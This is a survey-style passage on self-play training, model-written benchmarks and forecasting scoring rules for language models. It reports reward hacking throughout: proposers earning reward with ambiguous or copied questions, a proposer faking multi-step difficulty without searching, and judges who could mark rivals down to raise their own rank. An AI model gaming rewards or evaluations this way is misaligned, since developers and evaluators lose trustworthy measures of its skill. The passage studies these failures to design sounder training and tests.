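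*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea in a simpler system. One model acts as both proposer and solver, and it receives only a topic, such as algebra word problems. The solver answers each question four times, and each answer that matches the majority earns a reward of 1. The proposer earns 1 if some but not all of the answers match, and 0 if all four are the same or all different.

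A sample problem from the paper shows how an error can become a training label. After twenty training steps, the proposer generated the problem 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The solver rounded 3.69 down to 3 and answered 235 instead of about 235.69. If most of the four answers contain the same rounding error, training rewards it. Chen and colleagues warn that their method cannot correct errors that the model makes consistently.

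For programming, the proposer writes five tests along with each problem, and the solver earns the share of tests that its program passes. The results, in percent, are for models with three billion parameters:

| Training | Three-digit multiplication | Linear equations | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 44.0 | 32.0 |
| Reward only for the right answer format | 82.6 | 55.3 | not tested |
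| Solver trained, proposer never updated | 93.4 | 56.3 | 34.3 |
| Both trained | 94.8 | 60.0 | 39.1 |

On linear equations, rewarding only the correct format produced about 70% of the gain. Training the proposer added 1 to 5 points, not much more than the variation between runs. These figures are somewhat inflated because Chen and colleagues report the best test score each run reached during training.

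### Repeated samples and distinct models

Both systems measure disagreement by sampling one model repeatedly, which is a poor substitute for comparing different models. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) argues that variation among one model's answers mainly reveals ambiguity in the data, while disagreement between models reveals gaps in their knowledge. If so, R-Zero rewards its proposer for the less useful kind of disagreement.

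Repeated samples from one model also share more errors than answers from different models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates. The correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.73 to 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.37 to 0.60 when they came from different ones. In *LLMs as a Jury*, one answer from each of four models beat the majority of 32 answers from a single model.

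A stronger solver may make the problem worse, because it can be consistent without being right. In a small test reported in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 answered 48 graduate-level science questions ten times each. At least eight of the ten answers agreed on 88% of the questions, but the most common answer was right on only 58%. R-Zero's proposer would receive a reward of at most 0.4 for each of those consistent questions, including the ones the solver consistently got wrong.

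*Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) replaces R-Zero's single solver with three. Two are the same Qwen model with different amounts of randomness in its answers, and the third is a Llama model with three billion parameters. Each solver's most common answer from ten samples counts as its vote. The proposer gets extra reward for the entropy of the three votes, which is 0 if they all agree, 0.58 if they split two to one and 1 if all three differ.

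Suppose both Qwen solvers always answer A and the Llama solver always answers B. Each solver is consistent when sampled alone, so R-Zero's reward would be zero, but the panel's votes split two to one. After one round, the trained solver scored 1.34 points higher on three competition benchmarks than with R-Zero's reward and 0.60 points lower on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. One round is too short to show whether a mixed panel delays the collapse.

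The panel's reward also has weaknesses. If the Llama model is weaker than the others, the proposer can earn 0.58 with problems that only the Llama model gets wrong. The ambiguous train question might also split the votes. Disagreement between models is more useful when an outcome eventually shows which one was right, as a later section explains.

### Which part of the loop needs a checker

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, investigated where such a system needs contact with the truth. Their proposer writes a Python program and an input, and their solver predicts what the program will print. Because a computer can run the program, the researchers could add the true output to some parts of the loop and withhold it from others:

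- The proposer earns more when the solver fails more often. Failure means disagreeing either with the true output or with the output that the proposer claimed.
- The solver's answers earn rewards either for matching the true output or for agreeing with one another. In the second case, an answer earns the share of the sixteen answers in its group that match it.
- A gate can admit a question to training only if the program runs and prints the same thing twice. Without the gate, every readable question enters.

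A repeat of the experiment used a tiny language in which every valid expression has exactly one whole-number result. Before training, the model, Qwen3-4B, scored 14% on Python and 53% on the tiny language.

| Proposer scored against | Solver scored against | Gate | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true output | true output | yes | 71% | 61% |
| true output | other answers | yes | 67% | 63% |
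| its own claim | other answers | yes | 67% | 60% |
| true output | true output | no | 0.2% | 50% |
| its own claim | true output | no | 0.6% | 58% |
| true output | other answers | no | 0.2% | 38% |
| its own claim | other answers | no | 0.7% | 18% |

Every combination of rewards worked with the gate, and every combination failed on Python without it, including the one that scored both models against the true output. In that run, the proposer had started writing programs whose output depended on chance or on details of how numbers are displayed, so the true output had become nearly useless as a guide. The tiny language doesn't allow such programs, and solvers that were scored against the true output in that language stayed near their starting accuracy.

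Solvers rewarded for agreeing collapsed in both languages. Within about 200 steps on Python, their answers agreed almost perfectly and were almost all wrong. Solvers agree most easily on ambiguous questions, so the reward was higher for bad questions than for good ones.

This collapse happened faster when the proposer was scored against the true output, which Pu and colleagues call the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". Such a proposer concentrates on clean, well-structured programs, and on those programs a solver rewarded only for agreement reaches a shared wrong answer sooner.

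Pu and colleagues also let a fraction of the failed programs through the gate. With a 5% leak, the gap between the solver's agreement and its true accuracy in training grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on the test questions barely changed. Test accuracy was still 65% with a 20% leak but fell to 0.4% with a 40% leak. Even with the 40% leak, the average over a broader set of tests was slightly above its starting level, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse. In another run, a 5% leak introduced after 150 steps cut accuracy to 48% by step 500, against 69% with a strict gate. They don't explain why a late leak did more harm than the same leak from the start.

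The third row of the table matters most for questions without answer keys. The solver went from 14% to 67% although no reward depended on the true output. The interpreter only confirmed that each question had a definite answer. For some subjects, confirming that an answer exists may be much easier than finding it, but in Python a single run of the program does both.

### A learned check for valid questions

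An interpreter cannot check mathematics problems written in ordinary language, so Li and colleagues trained the solver to identify invalid problems itself. GPT-5.6-Sol first labelled a set of R-Zero's questions as valid or invalid and solved the valid ones. The solver then learned from this set to answer with either a solution or the word "invalid".

In their system, R-Quest, the solver judges each question nine times. If more than half of the judgements are "invalid", the proposer earns a negative reward. Otherwise, it earns a reward for split answers, as in R-Zero, but only if the question also passes a novelty check. A frozen copy of the original model compares the question with eight others from the batch and rejects it if any of them is the same type of problem. A question whose type makes up 10% of the batch passes about 43% of the time, and one whose type makes up 30% passes only 6%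 of the time.

R-Quest reached its best score, 51.92, after ten rounds, 17.32 points above R-Zero at the same stage. From the fourth round on, GPT-5.6-Sol judged at least 94.5% of the proposer's questions valid. The gains collapsed in the later rounds without the validity check but declined only mildly without the novelty check.

The labels were still poor. In the tenth round, the solver's majority answer was right on 55% of valid questions. On a separate set of questions, the solver rejected 86% of the invalid ones, but the reported balanced accuracy of 73% implies that it also rejected about 40% of the valid ones. A stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, checked validity during training and then judged the results, so any type of flaw it overlooks would go unnoticed in both training and evaluation.

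### Paying for questions that teach something useful

A valid question of the right difficulty may still teach the solver nothing that the developer cares about. R-Zero's reward measures only how uncertain the solver is, as *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) points out. *CompassPlay* (2026) instead rewards the proposer for questions that would move the solver in a useful direction.

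Training on a question changes the solver's internal weights in a direction called the gradient, which can be calculated without actually changing them. CompassPlay calculates one gradient, g, from the new question with a verified solution, and another, r, from a small set of reference problems with known solutions. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(g, r) = (g · r) / (|g| |r|)

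The reward is 1 if training on the question would push the solver in exactly the same direction as training on the reference problems, 0 if the two directions are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. For a small training step, the product g · r approximates how much the step would improve the solver on the reference problems. Dividing this product by the lengths of the two gradients keeps the proposer from raising its reward with questions that merely produce large changes. A question can earn this reward only if the solver answers it correctly in some but not all attempts.

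The main test followed Absolute Zero, an earlier system in which a model writes and solves programming tasks and a computer checks the answers. The proposer's reward in Absolute Zero is one minus the solver's success rate. CompassPlay replaced this reward and used 32 mathematics problems as the reference. Averaged over three runs with a seven-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 1.5 points higher on programming and 2.7 points higher on mathematics. The mathematics gain is about the size of the variation between runs with the new reward. Calculating gradients also increased the computation needed for training by about a third, and with equal computation the gains shrink to about 1.0 and 0.7 points.

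The same experiment gives little support for rewarding difficulty. Training with Absolute Zero's reward scored 1.9 points higher on programming and 0.3 lower on mathematics than a single run that trained only the solver.

A second test used Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a new one, with the proof of the original as the reference. The easiest way to match the reference was to copy the theorem, and by the 75th iteration 96% of the eligible new theorems were close copies. The researchers then multiplied the reward by one minus the overlap in wording between the two theorems, which reduced copying to below 0.5%. With this correction, the solver proved as many of 3,323 target theorems in 93 iterations as it had in 150 with the difficulty reward, and used 40% less computing time. After 150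 iterations it had proved 2,031, compared with 2,010 with the difficulty reward, so the method mainly sped up learning. Each of these results comes from one run.

CompassPlay needs verified solutions to both the new questions and the reference problems, so the new questions must come from a domain where a computer can check solutions. For other subjects, a developer can only hope that the skill carries over, as it did from programming to mathematics.

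### Dropping the difficulty reward

Questions can also look harder than they are. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains models to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. Its proposer starts from one passage, is supposed to search for related ones, and earns a reward for writing questions that are difficult for the solver. *Dr. Free* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the system and examined about 20,000 questions that the system had labelled as needing several passages. With a three-billion-parameter model, the proposer had written 99.995% of them without searching, and 96.4% of the answers were already in the starting passage. With a newer four-billion-parameter model, the figures were 85% and 84%.

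Dr. Free rewards the proposer for questions that can be answered only with all the evidence. It starts from a chain of facts in Wikidata, a public database, such as a film, its director and the director's birthplace. The proposer receives the chain with a passage about each item and writes a question whose answer is the last item. A frozen model then estimates the logarithm of the answer's probability, averaged over its word fragments, with different evidence in the prompt. The gain is

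(score with all the passages) − (best score with any shortcut)

The shortcuts are answering with no passages, with only the starting passage, with the results of a single search, or with any one passage from the chain. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.8 with all the passages and 0.3 with the best shortcut. The gain is log(0.8/0.3) = 0.98. If the article about the film mentions where its director was born, the starting passage alone might give 0.8, and the gain would be 0. The proposer is rewarded only for positive gains, with a cap of 3.

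This is close to Qiu, Carroll and Allen's score, but the answer comes from a database instead of another model, so a misconception the models share cannot become the label unless the database contains it.

The reward requires no repeated attempts by the solver, which made training the proposer more than seven times faster. The next table compares versions of the system, using the share of exactly correct answers averaged over seven question-answering benchmarks:

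| Proposer's training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Evidence reward (Dr. Free) | 0.375 |
| Difficulty reward | 0.343 |
| Both rewards | 0.340 |
| No training | 0.306 |

All four versions start from the chains of facts. Training with the difficulty reward worked better than no training, but adding the other reward brought no further improvement. In an audit of 100 questions from each system, a single passage was enough to answer 88% of Dr. Zero's questions, 51% of those from the chains with the difficulty reward, and 5% of Dr. Free's.

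Dr. Free can guarantee a correct answer because it chooses the answer before writing the question. This limits it to facts that someone has already recorded.

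## Testing models with questions written by other models

Choosing the answer before writing the question also helps when the aim is to test models instead of training them. Strong models quickly outgrow human-written tests, which are expensive to replace. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, offered a $500,000 prize pool to attract good submissions. If models write the questions, difficulty can rise with their abilities, but the writer needs an incentive to avoid faulty questions, and R-Zero's proposer had none.

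### Duels with puzzles

In *The Token Games*, Henniger and Poesia (2026) have two language models take turns as proposer and solver. The format is based on public contests in sixteenth-century Italy, where mathematicians built reputations by setting each other problems. Each puzzle is a Python function that returns true or false, and a solution is any input that makes it return true. For example, a function might return true for two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633, so 89 and 97 would be a solution.

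1. The proposer writes a puzzle and, privately, its own solution.
2. A computer runs the function on that solution. If the result is not true, the solver gets a point and the round ends.
3. Otherwise, the solver sees the function and gives an input.
4. If the solver's input fails, the proposer gets a point. If it works, the round is a draw.

A duel has 14 rounds. Each model proposes in seven and solves in seven, and the one with more points wins. Both models see the earlier puzzles and results, so a proposer can make its puzzles harder if the opponent keeps solving them.

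Without the second step, a proposer could win every round with a function that always returns false. In one duel, Grok 4.20 asked for an x that equals zero and makes 1/x negative. Its intended answer was −0.0, which works in standard computer arithmetic, but Python reports an error on division by zero. No input could solve the puzzle, so Grok lost the point. A proposer can't gain from ambiguity here, as R-Zero's could, because the function gives a definite result for every input.

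The proposer has to know a solution, but it doesn't have to be able to find one from scratch. For example, anyone who multiplies two large primes knows the factors of the product, while everyone else has to search for them. Henniger and Poesia gave each model its own valid puzzles without its notes, and GPT-5.4, the strongest proposer, solved only 82.8% of its own. A proposer that could reliably compute a modern cryptographic hash, a code from which nobody can recover the original input, could stump any solver without showing much skill. The strongest proposers already favoured puzzles of this type. Outside the duels, three models solved 45% of the valid cryptography puzzles and 94% of those about manipulating digits.

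### Solving and proposing

Henniger and Poesia spent about $2,400 running 918 duels among 18 models, all of which have since been superseded. Models that solved more puzzles also tended to win more rounds as proposers, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The table shows some of the models.

| Model | Valid puzzles solved | Rounds won as proposer | Own solution wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 60.4% | 6.2% |
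| GPT-5.5 | 97.6% | 38.2% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5, low reasoning effort | 89.3% | 9.5% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.7% | 33.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.9% | 11.6% | 51.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.5% | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| All 18 models | 77.4% | 16.3% | 28.2% |

Henniger and Poesia conclude that good puzzles are much harder to create than to solve, but their scoring exaggerates the difference. A proposer wins only if its own solution works and the solver fails, so proposers as a group can't win often when solvers are good. The proposers' mistakes are better evidence that creating puzzles is harder. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a puzzle that required large whole numbers with u² − 61v² = 1, used the right theory, and lost the point because of a multiplication error. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 solved 89% of its opponents' puzzles, but its own solution was wrong for two thirds of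 the puzzles it wrote.

The rankings were stable, correlating at 0.95 across three repetitions of the tournament. The final ranking correlated at 0.69 with Humanity's Last Exam and at 0.84 with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. In the separate attempts, three models solved 96% of Claude Haiku 4.5's puzzles but only 23% of GPT-5.4's, so a proposer's wins reflect how hard its puzzles are. Some points depend on other things, though. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 lost one round because it put formatting marks around a correct solution.

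### Questions that only one of two solvers gets right

*Ask-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses mathematics problems in ordinary language, which no program can check directly. The model being tested, the asker, must write a question that exactly one of two solvers answers correctly. This rewards disagreement, as R-Zero does, but a separate model also supplies an answer to the question. A single solver would make the task trivial, because any model can write a question that is far too easy or impossibly hard.

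Before writing its final question, the asker puts four probing questions to both solvers and sees their answers with short summaries of their reasoning. In one session, the solvers were a three-billion-parameter Ministral model and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. As a probing question, the asker, Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked how many eight-letter sequences of A, B and C never contain "AB". The Qwen model correctly answered 2,584, while the Ministral model answered 1,393. For its final question, Gemini asked how many six-letter sequences of A, B, C and D never contain "AB". The Qwen model again answered correctly, with 2,911, and the Ministral model answered 2,397, so Gemini succeeded.

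To grade the final question, a cross-check solver, another copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro, answers it three times. If the three answers differ, the asker fails. If they agree, a solver counts as correct when its answer matches them. This makes asking for a coin toss a poor strategy. If every model says heads or tails at random, the three answers agree 25% of the time, and exactly one solver then matches them half the time, so the asker succeeds 12.5% of the time. If the asker only needed the two solvers to differ, it would succeed 50% of the time.

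Each asker met all 190 possible pairs of 20 solvers, ten times each.

| Asker | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | 27.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 25.2% |

Pratt and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 50 questions without probing any solvers, then tried each question on every pair. The questions split the pair in 16.3% of cases, and both solvers were right in 81.7%. They conclude that most of the asker's performance comes from tailoring questions to the pair. Some of it may come from trial and error, since the rules let the asker reuse a probing question. If every question had a 16.3% chance of splitting any pair, four probes would find at least one that worked in 51% of sessions.

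The successful questions mostly reflect a real difference in ability. The weaker solver was the correct one in only 8.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's successes, and in 3.1% when the two solvers differed greatly in size.

### When the key is another model's answer

The cross-check solver may be wrong, but Pratt and colleagues reply that it doesn't need to verify anything, because Ask-E measures how well the asker can produce a certain pattern of answers. They compare it to an exam whose author never works out the correct answer but sees part of the class agree on one answer while the rest give a variety of others. Writing such a question takes almost the same skill whether or not the shared answer is correct. When they regraded every session with Claude Opus 5, which belongs to a different model family from all the askers and solvers, no success rate changed by more than 0.6 percentage points.

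That makes Ask-E a reasonable test of the asker, but its grades are weaker evidence of who was right. For example, if an asker poses the rolling-circle puzzle and the cross-check answers "three" every time, a solver that correctly answers "four" is marked wrong and the asker still succeeds.

The LessWrong post *how to measure intelligence beyond human scale* argues that duels like the Token Games leave out open-ended reasoning, and that using models as judges only shifts the problem to the judge, which must be at least as capable as the systems it evaluates. Ask-E has an advantage for testing very strong models because its cross-check only has to be as capable as the solvers, so weaker models can grade a stronger asker. However, a question that neither solver can answer counts as a failure, so the asker gets no credit for ability far beyond theirs.

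Pratt and colleagues also used the task for training. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model against twelve solvers that were no better than it at mathematics, and its success rate rose in all three runs. Its average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks changed by between −0.7 and +3.1 points, though it never received feedback on its own answers. To keep stronger models out of the process, the model served as its own cross-check and answered only once. With no repeated answers to compare, the coin toss would succeed half the time. Pratt and colleagues saw no such cheating, but a longer run would give the model more chances to discover it.

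### Models that grade one another

In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) have models grade each other's answers instead of using a program or a cross-check. They first published the method in February as PeerRank. Twelve models write 35 questions each. Every model answers all 420 questions, then marks the other eleven models' answers from 1 to 10. The answers appear in random order and without names. A model's score is the average of the marks it receives.

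The method does not reward models for writing good questions, and many of the questions were unoriginal. Six of the twelve models wrote the same well-known riddle about five machines that make five widgets in five minutes, and five wrote a question about the capital of Australia. A human reader counted 346 distinct tasks among the 420. Of the 77 questions about current events, 23 had no definite answer.

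To see whether the marks track the truth, Margalit and colleagues applied the same grading to two benchmarks with answer keys. The correlation between a model's average mark and its accuracy was 0.904 on 264 questions from TruthfulQA and 0.873 on 611 mathematics problems from GSM8K. The marks that models gave their own answers were less reliable, with a correlation of 0.538 on TruthfulQA. The first two correlations are much better than the result Qiu, Carroll and Allen got on general knowledge, where models with higher predictability scores tended to be less accurate. But TruthfulQA and GSM8K have been public for years, and the judges may have learned the answers in training. The correlations show that the marks rank models well when the judges know the answer or can work it out, but they don't show how well the judges do on new questions that they would get wrong themselves.

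The study also measured several biases:

- Most models gave their own answers higher marks than the other judges did. The ranking leaves these marks out.
- Some models received higher marks when the judges could see their names.
- The first answer in a fixed order scored 0.39 points higher than it did in random order.
- Some judges were much harsher than others, and harsher judges tended to rank higher themselves, with a correlation of −0.685 between a model's generosity and its score.

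That last link comes partly from how the scores are calculated. A judge's marks affect every score except its own, so a judge that takes one extra point off every answer lowers each rival's average by 1/11, or 0.09 points, and moves up relative to all of them. A model could deliberately give every rival 1 instead of 8, which would lower each rival's average by 0.64 points without affecting its own. Under peer prediction, a judge would earn nothing for marks that ignore the quality of the answers. Margalit and colleagues' method has no such incentive to mark by quality, and it works only if the judges don't try to improve their own rank.

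### Ranking models in groups of three

In *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier method that compares models' answers to existing questions without asking any model for marks. They take three models at a time and treat each in turn as the judge of the other two. The judge votes for the model whose answers are closer to its own, and the model that both others vote against is ranked the worst of the three.

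To see when this works, let the models' accuracies be a, b and c, with c the lowest. The two better models must both be right on at least a + b − 1 of the questions, so they agree on at least that share. The worst model can match either of them on at most c + m, where m is the largest share of questions on which two models give the same wrong answer. Both better models therefore vote against the worst one whenever

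c < a + b − 1 − m

If three models have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%, the method is certain to find the worst one when m is below 10%. It often works at higher values of m too, because the formula assumes the least favourable overlap.

To rank a longer list, the operator can repeatedly remove the worst of three, or try every group of three and give more weight to judges that are doing well themselves. Dhurandhar and colleagues tested both versions on news summaries from 40 models, measuring how close summaries were by the word pairs they shared. On one of the two sets of articles, the weighted version scored 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement with a ranking based on reference summaries. Ranking models by their similarity to the most common wording scored 0.81.

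The method did very badly in simulations with few possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, two models that are both wrong always agree, so weak judges promote weak models. Shared training can have the same effect on longer answers. For example, two copies of a weak model agree on everything and would both vote against a much better third model.

### Trying the designs on the safety report

None of these designs answers the opening question of whether a hundred experiments show that a new model is safe to release. To turn that question into a puzzle duel, someone would have to write a function that returns true only for the right verdict, which requires already knowing the verdict. Duels can include unsolved problems if a program can check a proposed solution, but the proposer can't score with such a problem until it has solved it.

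Ask-E could accept the question, since its cross-check only has to give the same verdict three times. If that verdict depends on a hidden assumption that most models share, the assumption becomes part of the answer key. Claude Opus 5's close agreement with Gemini's grading is reassuring for mathematics, where an independent calculation usually reveals an error, but on a safety question a second model could easily make the same assumption.

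In Agents-as-Peers, twelve models would write safety reports and grade one another's. The grades would show which report the other models found most convincing, but evaluators in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' study also approved convincing answers, including many wrong ones. Ranking the reports in groups of three would do no better. That method fails when there are only two possible answers, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and comparing the wording of the full reports would favour whichever resembled the others.

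Disagreement between models is informative even without an answer key. If one strong model labels a release safe and another doesn't, at least one is wrong or they interpreted the question differently. Reviewers can start with the experiments on which the two models differ.

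## Scoring forecasts once the outcome is known

When two models disagree about something that will eventually be known, such as whether a regulator will approve a drug by December, the operator can record both forecasts, wait for the outcome and apply a proper scoring rule. Nobody has to judge the models' arguments. This works for events that resolve within weeks or months, but questions that resolve too late to score need other methods.

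### Why agreement separates no one

Suppose an event has true probability r and two forecasters give it probabilities p and q. The r(1 − r) part of the expected Brier loss is the same for both, so the difference between their expected losses is

(p − r)² − (q − r)² = (p − q)(p + q − 2r)

A negative result favours the first forecaster. If p and q are equal, the result is zero whatever r is. A question on which the whole panel agrees therefore does not help compare its members, even if they are all badly wrong.

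It takes many questions to tell which of two forecasters is better when they disagree only slightly. If the true probability is 70% and one forecaster says 70% while the other says 60%, the better forecaster's Brier score leads by 0.07 if the event happens and trails by 0.13 if it doesn't. The expected lead is only 0.01, and it takes about 340 independent such questions for the lead to reach twice its standard error. If the second forecaster says 50% instead, the disagreement doubles and the number of questions needed falls to a quarter, about 84.

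### Two ways to reward dissent

An operator who wants forecasters to speak up when they disagree might add a bonus for distance from the panel. Suppose the bonus is w times the squared distance between a forecast p and the panel's mean m. A forecaster who believes the probability is r then does best by maximizing

w(p − m)² − (p − r)²

For a weight w below 1, a forecaster with belief r and a panel mean of m gets the highest expected score by reporting p = (r − wm) / (1 − w). With a belief of 0.7, a panel mean of 0.6 and a weight of 0.2, the best report is 0.58/0.8 = 0.725. At this weight, the bonus pushes every dissenter further from the panel by a quarter of the original disagreement, so someone who believes 90% when the panel mean is 50% will report 100%. A bonus proportional to the distance itself is worse, because at the same weight even a forecaster who agrees with the panel gains by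 moving 10 points away from it.

The alternative is to reward each forecaster with their own proper score minus the average score of their peers. A forecaster cannot affect the peers' scores, so the best report is the same as under the plain scoring rule. If the peers all say 60% and the forecaster believes 70%, the expected relative score under the Brier rule is 0.01 for reporting 70% and zero for either exaggerating to 80% or copying the peers.

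An honest forecaster expects to gain the average squared distance between their own belief and the peers' forecasts. Disagreeing with peers therefore raises the expected score without a separate bonus, but only if the forecaster believes the dissenting forecast. This result requires peers to commit to their forecasts independently. If they copy forecasts they can see, a forecaster can gain by posting a misleading one first and correcting it later.

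Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, uses a relative score based on logarithms:

peer score = 100 × [ln p − average of ln pⱼ]

Here p is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, and the average is over the probabilities pⱼ that the other forecasters gave that outcome. All participants' scores add to zero. If everyone else said 60%, a forecaster who said 70% earns 15.4 points if the event happens and loses 28.8 if it doesn't. In the same case, a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% expects to score 2.2 points by reporting 70% and −0.7 by reporting 80%.

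The subtraction also corrects for difficulty, since a surprising outcome lowers everyone's logarithmic score. But the result depends on who the other forecasters are, so 15 points against casual users does not indicate the same skill as 15 points against strong forecasters.

### Why prizes for rank reward gambling

A relative score stays proper only if the reward is proportional to it. Many contests instead pay the top few places, and developers tend to adopt whichever model tops a benchmark. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives a simple example of how this rewards gambling.

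Someone secretly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, a long series of further tosses will come up heads two thirds of the time, and otherwise one third of the time. Forecasters must give a probability of heads for every toss in the series before seeing any of them. An honest forecaster gives one half each time. The table shows the average logarithmic score per toss, where higher is better.

| Forecast for every toss | Series favours heads | Series favours tails | Average |
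|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 (honest) | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but almost never wins a long contest against the other two, because one of them has always guessed right.

An election can serve as the secret coin. In September 2024, many questions about 2025 depended on who would win the American presidency. An honest forecaster would have averaged over both results, while one who wanted to top a leaderboard would have picked a winner and answered every question as if that candidate would win. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest said they had aimed "to maximize my probability of winning" instead of answering each question as accurately as possible. They also valued predictions less when many competitors shared them, so the prize rewarded distance from the crowd much as a distance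 bonus does.

Paleka and colleagues were unsure whether language models gamble like this, because the models' forecasts were not very consistent. But even if no model gambles on purpose, when a developer tests many models with different biases, the one whose bias happens to match events will come first, and its score will overstate its skill.

They recommend scoring forecasters over several separate periods that do not depend on the same event. In the coin example, a gambler beats the honest forecaster overall only by guessing right in more than 75% of the periods. With four periods, the gambler must guess right in all four, which has a one in sixteen chance of happening.

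### Questions that could divide good forecasters

Scoring forecasts on hundreds of questions requires someone to write and resolve those questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used language models that can search the web to do both.

1. One agent reads a news article or company forecast, does some research and proposes up to seven rough questions.
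2. Another agent turns each into a precise yes-or-no question with definitions, dates and a source that will settle it.
3. Separate agents grade its quality, its clarity and whether a machine could resolve it. Only questions with the top grade on all three survive.
4. A final step removes duplicates.

The agents produced 14,073 questions from 2,500 starting texts, and 1,499 of the questions were kept. All were about events in the last months of 2025, such as whether New Zealand would recognise the State of Palestine.

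The instructions require questions on which two good forecasters could differ by at least 20 percentage points without either being obviously wrong. This rules out coin tosses, on which everyone should say 50%, and share prices, where a forecaster can hardly improve on the options market. R-Zero also rewarded its proposer for questions that produced disagreement, but it rewarded ambiguous questions as much as hard ones. Here, the clarity check is meant to remove ambiguous questions before anyone forecasts, and the outcomes eventually settle the rest.

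The 20-point test relies on an agent's judgement of how forecasters might differ, which may be unreliable. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models to name in advance the factual sub-questions on which their own forecasts would disagree. On 59 basketball games and 15 events from Metaculus, the predictions matched the real points of disagreement less often than a random shuffle would have. Collecting several forecasts for each question and measuring their spread would be a more direct test.

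Bosse and colleagues resolved the questions with three agents based on Gemini 3 Pro, and consulted a fourth, based on Claude Opus 4.5, on the 131 questions where the three disagreed. About 29% of the questions resolved yes. An expert checked 100 resolutions by hand and found four errors, of which two were wrong answers and two were questions that the system should have annulled. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that the resolver errs on 4.9% of questions, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%. They also estimate that 3.9% of the questions need annulling, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus.

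Outside forecasters who rated 149 of the questions were less favourable, accepting 75% and judging 17% trivial or uninteresting and 8% ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The agents had most trouble confirming that something obscure had not happened. For example, they failed to establish whether the US Treasury had added at least five Venezuela-linked names to a sanctions list, because a lack of news reports is weak evidence that it had not.

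Bosse and colleagues then tested several models, all since superseded, on the questions. One model researched each question on the web, and either the same model or another turned the research into a probability.

| Forecasting model | Research by | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 | 0.155 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 |
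| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.179 |

Always forecasting 29% would have scored 0.207. The first three models were given the same research, so the differences between their scores reflect how well they weighed it. All the models gave yes too high a probability on average, with mean forecasts between 37% and 42%.

More research improved the results a little. On 500 of the questions, Gemini 3 Pro's loss fell from 0.141 to 0.132 when an agent first wrote and forecast three to five sub-questions. But the agents researched the sub-questions two days after the main questions, so some of the gain may come from fresher news.

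### Wrong outcomes and leaked outcomes

A scoring rule rewards honest forecasts of the recorded outcome, which is not always the true one. If 5% of records are wrong at random, an event with a 1% chance of happening has a 5.9% chance of a recorded "yes", so 5.9% is the best forecast. Paleka and colleagues analyse the simpler tactic of keeping every forecast within fixed limits. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a share η of the records is wrong, the best limits under the logarithmic score are 2η/(1 + 2η) and 1/(1 + 2η). With Bosse and colleagues' estimated error rate, these limits are about 9% and 91%.

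To avoid waiting for outcomes, developers often test models on past events while trying to restrict them to older information. Paleka and colleagues describe how the answer can still leak. In 2021, someone could sensibly have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model asked this in a 2025 test can work out that the answer is no, because a "yes" could not have been known before 2026.

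Search engines leak outcomes more directly. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) repeated the original web searches for 60 settled questions, with a filter for pages published before the forecast date. Depending on the search service, the filtered results nearly stated the outcome for 43% to 92% of the questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier loss of 0.080 with the leakiest results, against 0.224 with results saved while the questions were still open. The benchmark therefore saves search results every two days before an event resolves and replays them to models afterwards.

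### Choosing a rule for training

An operator can also use the score as a training reward. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*) compared five scoring rules by training the same open model, GPT-OSS-120B, with each one. They trained it on 7,076 questions about past news events and supplied articles from before the forecast date as evidence. They used a variant of group relative policy optimization, which R-Zero also uses, with groups of eight forecasts per question.

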